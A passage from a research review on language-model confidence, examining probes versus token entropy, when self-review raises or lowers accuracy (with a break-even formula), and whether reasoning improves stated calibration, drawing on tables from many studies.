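| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 68.0 → 66.5 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.52 (0.43–0.60) |
| Mistral-7B | AQUA-RAT | 6.5 → 13.0 | 2.85 → 0.49 | 0.54 (0.42–0.66) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 19.0 → 79.5 | 1.57 → 4.53 | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 55.0 → 45.0 | 0.98 → 4.27 | 0.53 (0.45–0.61) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQUA-RAT | 29.0 → 14.5 | 3.27 → 4.56 | 0.61 (0.51–0.72) |
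| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 15.5 → 41.5 | 0.67 → 2.21 | 0.65 (0.57–0.73) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 81.0 → 52.0 | 0.67 → 1.57 | 0.69 (0.61–0.76) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQUA-RAT | 23.0 → 63.5 | 1.24 → 2.53 | 0.58 (0.49–0.66) |

Entropy fell in Mistral and rose in the other two models, whether or not accuracy improved, probably because it measures uncertainty about the first word. That word may be the answer itself after a prompt that ends in "Answer:", but after "Solution:" the model may just be choosing between "To" and "Step". Vera accepts that this entropy doesn't measure doubt about the answer. The musing prompt did not reproduce the relationships between the signals and accuracy that appeared with reasoning.

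Qwen on ARC-Challenge has both the highest AUROC and the largest fall in accuracy. Vera takes this to mean that a model can hold useful information and fail to turn it into a correct choice. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning prompt for multiple-choice questions ended with "Final answer:", which may have led models to skip the reasoning or garble the reply. Unreadable replies counted as wrong, and scores of 6.5% and 14.5% on five-option questions are below the 20% expected from guessing.

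The probe results are also fragile. In a separate check, each probe had only about 40 test questions and scored 0.95 or higher on its training questions, a sign of heavy overfitting. On the test questions, the probe did better with the direct prompt than with the reasoning prompt in seven of the nine combinations, which makes sense if success depends partly on reasoning the model hasn't written yet.

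None of these studies compares answer-token entropy with a probe on the same questions, with and without reasoning. For answer belief, the closest evidence is how often the probe and the forced answer in *Reasoning Theater* match the final answer:

| Questions and models | Probe and forced answer along the chain |
|---|---|
| MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Both are accurate early, so reasoning has little gap to close |
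| GPQA-Diamond, the same two models | Both start low and improve together |
| MMLU, distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | The probe improves while forced answers lag; in the 14B and 32B models they get worse in the second half |

In the two large models, the output and the answer belief mostly change together and agree by the end. In the small distilled models, the two diverge partway through, perhaps because those models do poorly when suddenly asked for an answer. These results cover only which option each signal favors, so the two signals could still differ in confidence.

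Reasoning seems to widen the gap between how well a model's activations predict correctness and how well its token confidence does. Without reasoning, the activations in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* explained 58% of the variation in recalibrated token confidence just before the answer. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 from token confidence. After reasoning, the probe in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reached 0.95, while Welch and colleagues found that answer-token confidence had lost much of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't show how much of the widening is due to reasoning.

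## When does reviewing its own answer make a model more accurate?

Review makes a model more accurate when it corrects more answers than it spoils, which is harder when more of the first answers are right. In most experiments where the model reviews its answer without outside feedback, accuracy changes by a few points in either direction, though a prompt that encourages the model to change its answer can cause much larger losses. Some of the reported gains probably come from letting the model reason or finish its answer, which doesn't require a review.

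### The break-even condition

Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $b$ the share of right answers that review spoils, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy after review is

$$p'=p(1-b)+(1-p)f$$

This is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{f}{b}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If review spoils 5% of right answers and fixes 15% of wrong ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55%, because $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.15=0.55$. A model that starts at 80% falls to 79% with the same review, because there are four right answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix. To raise accuracy from 90%, review must fix wrong answers at more than 9 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and from 95%, at more than 19 times.

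If a model ignored its first answer and drew a new one in the same way, its expected accuracy would not change, so a useful review has to do better than a fresh attempt. If both rates stayed constant over repeated reviews, accuracy would approach $f/(b+f)$, which is 75% in this example, so repetition would help only if accuracy started below that level.

### Early results and the reply

By 2023, several studies had reported large gains from having models correct themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. They asked a model a question, then had it criticize its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. When they used the answer key to stop the process at the first right answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to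 judge for itself whether its answer was right, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

The answer key sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. It also makes guessing effective on a test with five options. A model that guessed among the remaining options each time it learned it was wrong would fix half its errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%, almost the reported score.

Without the answer key, accuracy mostly fell:

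| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every row except the GPT-3.5 ones is based on 200 questions, so a three-point drop means only six fewer correct answers. The drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA and for Llama 2 are far too large to be noise.

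Huang and colleagues also criticized how earlier work had measured gains from review. In one text-generation task, review had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When they added those instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before review and 75.1 after it. The number of responses a method uses also matters. On GSM8K, several copies of a model criticizing one another reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

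Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the prompts were biased because asking a model to "find problems" suggests that there are some. They used a neutral prompt, which asked whether the response gave the most appropriate answer, and set the temperature to zero. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" prompt | Neutral prompt |
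|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

With the neutral prompt, self-review no longer lowered accuracy, but it added only 0.6 to 1.1 points. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 gained one right answer out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues report a much larger average gain for Qwen2.5-14B, from 73.7% to 85.4%. But that model's first answers on GSM8K were 10.7 points less accurate than the 3B version's, so something was probably wrong with the first prompt or with how the model replied to it.

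Prompt wording seems to matter more than temperature. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and both models still became less accurate after reviewing their answers. In the later experiments, a higher temperature made GPT-3.5's reviews worse but hardly affected GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3.5 gave its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 gave its reasons first.

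GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning. Reviewing those answers raised its accuracy to 75.92% when it reasoned before giving a verdict, but lowered it to 74.77% when it gave the verdict first. Chain-of-thought prompting without review also scored 75.92%. Each change from the baseline is seven questions, but the results fit the idea that review can act as a delayed chain of thought.

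### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

A single accuracy figure combines two abilities that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured separately in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their "confidence level" is the chance that a right answer stays right after review ($1-b$), and their "critique score" is the chance that a wrong one becomes right ($f$). The review prompt only asked the question again.

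Across 11 models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 model-benchmark pairs and fell in seven, with a median change of +0.8 points. The last column in this selection of results is the break-even ratio $p/(1-p)$.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Reviewed | Spoiled ($b$) | Fixed ($f$) | $f/b$ | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 81.3% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
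| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | 61.2% | 60.9% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BoolQ | 65.5% | 75.9% | 6.1% | 41.5% | 6.8 | 1.9 |

On GSM8K, review makes the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, more accurate and the stronger one, GPT-4 Turbo, less accurate. This happens even though the ratio of the percentage of wrong answers fixed to the percentage of right answers spoiled is almost the same for both. GPT-4 Turbo has so few wrong answers to begin with that fixing 23.9% of them gains fewer right answers than it loses by spoiling 3.2% of its right ones.

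Changing the review prompt usually improves one ability and weakens the other. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B two other review prompts, one that stressed confidence in correct answers and one that encouraged the model to look for errors. The accuracies below are calculated from their rates using the formula above.

| Review prompt | Right answers kept, average | Wrong answers fixed, average | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ |
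|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 71.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Question asked again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| Stress on confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 75.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Stress on errors | 67.8% | 48.7% | 69.1% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

The prompt that fixes the most errors gives the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. The method can't distinguish a model that keeps a wrong answer it could correct from one that lacks the information to correct it.

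Reviewing an answer can make a model much less accurate on two-option questions. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models for brief answers without explanation, then told them, "Please think again carefully." The models judged whether arguments were logically valid in one task and what had caused an event in the other.

| Model and task | First answer | Second answer | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
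|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, validity | 62% | 66% | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, validity | 66% | 45% | 83% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 2, validity | 68% | 33% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, causation | 67% | 66% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, causation | 70% | 60% | 51% | 86% |
| Mistral Large 2, causation | 68% | 45% | 80% | 100% |

On review, Mistral reversed nearly every validity judgement, so its final accuracy was roughly equal to its original error rate. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its errors on the same task. That rate would be impressive if only wrong answers were reviewed, but selecting them would require knowing the correct answers.

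How often models changed their answers depended strongly on the wording of the request and what came before it. Mistral kept 13% of its causal judgements after the plain prompt, but 98% when the prompt called double-checking routine and followed a question about its confidence. Reasoning beforehand also helped. When GPT-4 Turbo used a structured reasoning method, its accuracy on causal judgement rose from 71% to 76% after the same request that had lowered it by 10 points without the method.

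When a model keeps its answer after review, that can be a sign that the answer is right, even if its second answers are worse overall. GPT-4 Turbo's causal judgements were right 89% of the time when it kept them and 42% when it changed them. But it kept only 39% of its causal judgements and 12% of its validity judgements.

### Detecting an error and fixing it

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, split the review into a verdict and a revision, so that they could see where it fails. Gemma 3 27B went through three steps on 7,227 TriviaQA questions, with greedy decoding throughout:

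1. It gave a short answer without reasoning and stated its confidence.
2. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and replied "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct.
3. It saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and gave what it believed was the correct answer.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after it reviewed its own answers. It marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had marked as incorrect and 27% of the wrong answers it had marked as correct. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were right.

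The size of the gain and the reported significance test together imply that review fixed about 310 wrong answers and spoiled about 40 right ones. That makes $f$ about 18% and $b$ less than 1%, a ratio of around 20. A ratio of 3.1 would be enough for review not to lower accuracy, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by about three to one. Gemma rarely rejects an answer, which leaves most of its errors in place but also keeps it from spoiling many right answers.

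This reluctance depends on how plausible the answer is. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the test on 1,929 questions, using wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on those questions. It may endorse its own errors more often partly because of a bias toward its own answers. A simpler explanation is that a model's own errors are by definition the wrong answers it rates as most plausible.

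### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from neuroscience between first-order and second-order confidence. First-order confidence comes from the same signal used to choose the answer, which in a language model is the token probability. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, as when a person recalls a name and then recognizes that it's wrong.

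A first-order system can sometimes detect its own errors, although some argue that it can't because the answer it chose always has the highest probability. An answer with a probability of 0.3 can be the top choice and still be more likely wrong than right, and Gemma's token probabilities did predict correctness, with an AUROC of 0.76. However, a first-order signal can't favor a different answer over the one it has just selected.

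Gemma's behavior suggests a second signal besides token probability. Among its wrong answers, token probability barely predicted which ones it would flag (AUROC about 0.5), while the confidence it had stated earlier was a better predictor (AUROC above 0.7).

They trained linear probes to look for this signal in the model's activation at the line break just after the answer, before the instruction to verify. The table shows the AUROC for a probe at layer 30 of 62 and for the best combination of output signals, such as token probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict.

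| What is predicted | Answers | Output signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The verdict, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows show that Gemma's verdict on its answer is largely determined before it is prompted for one. The probe predicts this verdict, which differs from accuracy because Gemma accepts most of its errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at only 0.46 with correctness. Kumaran and colleagues describe the result as information about the model's accuracy, which is the same confusion that Lu found in correctness probes.

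The last row is the most interesting for self-review, because no output signal separated the errors Gemma could fix from those it couldn't. The probe separated them slightly, but its score of 0.614 is too low to base a decision on. For Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 58.5% to 63.2%, the probe scored 0.679 against 0.575 for the output signals. For Gemma, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the probe scored 0.86 against 0.51.

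The probe also scored 0.81 to 0.86 on wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma had usually answered those questions correctly itself, so the probe may be predicting little more than whether Gemma knew the answer. The combined output signals scored 0.64 to 0.71 on these answers, which is above chance, although the main text suggests otherwise. A probe trained to detect fixable errors on one task failed on the other, so there is no sign of a general signal that the model can correct an error.

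Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether Gemma uses the activation after the answer. They measured how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers it endorses, $F$ is the share of wrong answers it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that it endorses both equally often.

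In the first test, replacing the activations at the answer's tokens with averages taken over other answers cut $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. The original activations were then restored one at a time. Restoring the one at the line break raised $d'$ to 0.89, and restoring the one at the answer's last token, at an earlier layer, brought it back completely. Restoring the one at the token after the line break had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too.

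In the second test, they left the answer intact and erased single activations. Erasing the one at the line break after the answer had no effect. Erasing the one at the last answer token at layer 27 lowered $d'$ to 0.82, and erasing both lowered it to 0.31. The line-break activation is therefore enough to restore most of the verdict, but it isn't necessary, because the last answer token carries much of the same information. Both tests concern only the verdict, so they don't show that the same activation helps Gemma find a better answer.

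### Critique, or just another attempt?

Gemma's accuracy may also have improved because it wrote more when revising. The first prompt banned reasoning and explanation, but the revised answers often contained both. Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the cause of the gain, but not the additional writing.

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that chain-of-thought prompting without review raised Llama 3 8B from 75.6% to 81.2% on TriviaQA. That gain is larger than Gemma's on the same benchmark, although the models are different.

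Sun also compared critique with plain rewriting on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Another model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative.

| Method | Passes | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 61.0% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 1 | 73.0% |
| Critique, then revise | 2 | 73.5% |
| Rewrite without critique | 2 | 73.5% |
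| Answer, then explain | 2 | 59.5% |

Having the model criticize its answer as well as rewrite it did not measurably improve accuracy over rewriting alone, and one pass of reasoning was about as accurate as either. With 200 questions, though, a difference of a few points could go undetected.

The gain from self-critique may not be real, because it depends on which model judges the answers. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, a different critique prompt raised the score from 61.1% to 64.1% when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. When Sun had other models judge the same texts, the score rose by 2.7 points with Qwen-235B but fell by 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra.

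The judges disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the first answer. On those 408 questions, the Llama judge found a gain of 7.1 points and GPT-6 Astra a loss of 7.4. On the 382 shorter revisions, none of the three judges found a clear difference. The first answers had a limit of 128 tokens and the revisions 256, and 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence. The Llama judge may have scored the longer revisions higher partly because they were finished. A stricter judge may instead have found more false claims in the longer text, but without human labels nobody can say which judge was right.

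### Cues to reconsider

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" or "let's re-evaluate" partway through a first answer, which looks like self-review. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning and used GPT-4o to label changes of strategy in more than a million reasoning traces. They found such changes in only 6.3% of them.

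The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right in 2.6% of traces with a change of strategy and 16.4% of traces without one. Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks, because over 80% of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On MATH-500 alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Adjusting for the problem and the temperature narrowed the gap to about 8 points. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy lowers accuracy, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already failing.

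Spontaneous changes of strategy didn't help even when uncertainty was high. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro put the fifth of traces with the highest average token entropy in a high-entropy group and the rest in a low-entropy group. On MATH-500, traces with a change of strategy were less accurate than traces without one, by 7.4 points in the high-entropy group and 22.9 points in the low-entropy group.

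Forcing the model to reconsider worked better. When the 1.5B model was run again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step," its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On cryptic crosswords, accuracy rose by 0.45 percentage points, with 5,380 attempts corrected and 5,004 made wrong.

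On MATH-500, those counts give a spoil rate of 22.8% and a fix rate of 23.3%. The rates are nearly equal, so the cue helped because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, any model that started above 51% accuracy would become less accurate. The review was much worse than Gemma's, even though it raised accuracy more.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that the cue helped more on high-entropy attempts. The break-even condition predicts this even if the cue works no better there, provided that high-entropy attempts are less often right. Entropy can still be a useful way to choose which answers to review. Take the model that starts at 80% and falls to 79% when it reviews everything. If it could pick out 30% of its answers that were only 50% accurate and review just those at the same rates, its overall accuracy would rise to 81.5%.

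### Models trained to review, and reasoning models

Training can improve the trade-off, while prompts mostly just shift it. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to produce the right answer when given a question and a first answer, which was right in some examples and wrong in others. Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches the right answer, but gives the model only the question.

| Benchmark | Training | First answer | Reviewed | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
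|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 39.3% | 40.3% | 75.2% | 17.7% |
| GSM8K | Review | 36.0% | 44.2% | 89.9% | 18.4% |
| MMLU | Ordinary | 48.6% | 48.9% | 70.3% | 28.6% |
| MMLU | Review | 51.2% | 55.5% | 85.5% | 24.0% |
| BoolQ | Ordinary | 63.6% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 42.8% |
| BoolQ | Review | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |

After training, the model's reviewed answers were more accurate on all three benchmarks, but mostly because it learned to keep right answers. The share of wrong answers it corrected hardly changed on GSM8K and fell on MMLU, so the claim that this training helps the model both keep right answers and fix wrong ones clearly holds only for BoolQ.

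The training examples had to include both right and wrong first answers. A model trained only on right first answers learned to keep every answer, while one trained only on wrong first answers learned to reject every answer, and its accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 58.8% to 41.5% after review. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning, which other researchers have also used to train self-correction.

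Reasoning models differ because their training rewards the final answer, and they do any checking in the chain of thought before giving that answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning and letting the model continue.

Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning in 81.9% of cases on MATH-500 and 42.7% on GSM8K, which has easier problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did so in under 6% of cases on GSM8K. Yet in 55–78% of cases, their final answer was right even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong result, so they had recovered from the error without mentioning it.

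Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the answers or solved the problems again. The models still recovered on newly written problems, and also when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The researchers then computed the average difference between activations in recovered answers and in ordinary right answers. Adding this difference to the activations made the models better at spotting errors, and subtracting it made them worse.

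The models were much less successful with errors they had made themselves. When the DeepSeek-R1 8B model's own reasoning on GSM8K ended in a wrong result, its final answer was right only about 11% of the time (1.9% of all questions), the highest rate for any model on either benchmark. A planted error like 3 + 4 = 6 contradicts something the model can easily compute, usually in a problem it can solve, whereas its own errors are ones it missed in any checking it did along the way. Gemma similarly rejected most of GPT-4o's wrong answers but endorsed most of its own. Tests with planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well a model reviews its own work.

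## Do reasoning and review make stated confidence more accurate?

Stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better after a model has reasoned, but on hard questions it stays well above the model's accuracy. Review has less predictable effects. The same review prompt can make one model more confident and another less confident, whether or not their answers are correct.

Differences in comparisons, confidence formats and starting points explain most of the apparent conflict between two 2025 studies of reasoning. One found that reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of ordinary models almost everywhere. The other found that reasoning models were overconfident and that more reasoning seemed to make this worse.

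### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used the same prompt to have every model reason to an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten labels from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The ordinary models therefore also reasoned step by step, but without special training for it.

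The test used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better than the ordinary model on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows results for three of the model pairs on the factual questions, with the ordinary model's figure first.

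| Ordinary → reasoning model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
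| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The reasoning models were better calibrated in all six rows, though they were less accurate in four of them. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain these results, even though it lowers an overconfident model's ECE when confidence doesn't change. The ordinary Qwen2.5 placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the 85% and 95% confidence bins, while R1-Distill spread its answers more widely.

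The count of 33 is slightly too high. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in reasoning mode, have identical figures on all six question sets, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. R1-Distill also had a higher ECE than its counterpart on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). If we exclude Qwen3 and count the R1-Distill result as an exception, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 26 of 30 pairings, so the overall finding still holds.

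Yoon and colleagues report three exceptions, all in AUROC. They found that ordinary models tended to state 95% when their result appeared among the options and 85% when they had to pick the nearest option. They call this an unearned advantage, but a result that matches no option is good evidence of a mistake.

To see when calibration improves, researchers cut each chain at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. On the factual questions, nearly all of the reasoning models' calibration measures improved steadily along the chain, while accuracy rose only a little. The ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written anything. The comparison may exaggerate the reasoning models' improvement, because their training didn't cover answering without a chain. In that condition, R1-Distill had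 an ECE of 0.150 on TriviaQA, worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5.

### One model at higher effort

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Their questions came from ARC-Challenge, five MMLU subjects, GPQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). In one prompt, they asked only for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the others, they asked for step-by-step analysis, for a confidence at every step, or for five guesses with a confidence in each. The choice of prompt made little difference.

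Stated confidence was mostly above 85%, even for wrong answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) was low on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where the models were usually right, and high on the other three datasets. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. A model that always gave 90% confidence would produce the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.05 at 85% accuracy and 0.50 at 40%. The study included no non-reasoning models, so it can't show that reasoning caused the overconfidence.

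The test of reasoning effort covered only Claude and o3-mini, at low, medium and high settings. Averaged over all the data, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. Results on StrategyQA hardly changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. The abstract's claim that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" therefore describes only part of the results.

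The claim rests largely on questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average stated confidence. That average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before reasoning from confidence stated after an answer, much as P(IK) differs from P(True). Confidence in a finished answer should ideally approach 1 when the attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails. Confidence rose on these questions even though every attempt failed, which is a real flaw.

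How serious this failing is depends on what happened to the other answers. If ECE on GPQA mostly reflects overconfidence, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the gap between them narrowed by only 5.5. A model that gets more answers right has good reason to be more confident overall. The always-wrong questions are, by selection, the ones where extra effort didn't help, so they show the harm from higher confidence but not the gain in accuracy.

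Questions that a model always gets wrong are also more likely to have faulty answer keys. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) inspected every apparent error that two models made on 100 TriviaQA questions. Of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors, four were right answers marked wrong and one was on a disputed question. The same problems accounted for four of Claude Sonnet 5's 12. If a model becomes more confident in a right answer that was marked wrong, its confidence has improved, but the change is scored as overconfidence. Nobody has measured how many of the always-wrong questions in the effort test have faulty answer keys.

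### Which explanation fits?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues asked whether confidence matches accuracy. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than ordinary ones and still be poorly calibrated. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, the ordinary models had ECEs of 0.431 to 0.494, and the reasoning models had lower but still poor ECEs of 0.186 to 0.396. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models trained by reinforcement learning. On programming problems, their stated confidence clustered around the same few values for right and wrong answers, even when training had rewarded calibration.

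The starting point of the extra reasoning explains the studies' opposite results better than question difficulty does. The cut-off test went from no chain to a complete one, and calibration improved along the chain on NonambigQA. The effort test started with models that already reasoned, and calibration worsened with effort on SimpleQA. When Yoon and colleagues lengthened finished chains by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve either. Difficulty explains why both studies found high ECE on hard questions, but not why calibration changed in opposite directions, since reasoning barely raised accuracy on either dataset.

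The format of the confidence report matters more than either abstract suggests. Mei and colleagues accepted only numbers, which they chose in order to avoid bias from tone and wording. Yoon and colleagues mainly used labels paired with ranges, but they repeated the factual tests with labels alone and with a free choice of number. These are the ECEs on NonambigQA:

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Labels with ranges | Labels only | Number only |
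|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.380 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.217 → 0.306 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.357 → 0.330 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off → on | duplicated figures | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.379 → 0.380 |

When the models stated their confidence as numbers instead of labels, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared for three of the four pairs. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the advantage remained for all four pairs but was mostly smaller than with labels. This is strong evidence that format contributed to the conflict, because the models and questions stayed the same.

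The advantage in ranking didn't depend on the format. With numbers on NonambigQA, AUROC rose in every pair, from 0.647–0.702 in the ordinary models to 0.725–0.796 in the reasoning models. The Qwen3 row is especially informative because it compares one model with itself. Turning reasoning on raised its AUROC from 0.659 to 0.725 while its ECE stayed at 0.38. Kumaran also found that stated confidence ranked answers better than recalibrated token probability in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models, whereas in ordinary models token probability had always won. (Part of that change may come from token probability getting worse after reasoning.)

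### Does the chain have to explore alternatives?

To test the effect of the chain's content, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill's chains in two ways. One version removed expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only what supported the final answer. The researchers also removed the passage in which R1-Distill assessed its own confidence. R1-Distill then read each edited chain and gave its answer and confidence again.

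| Chain the model read | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
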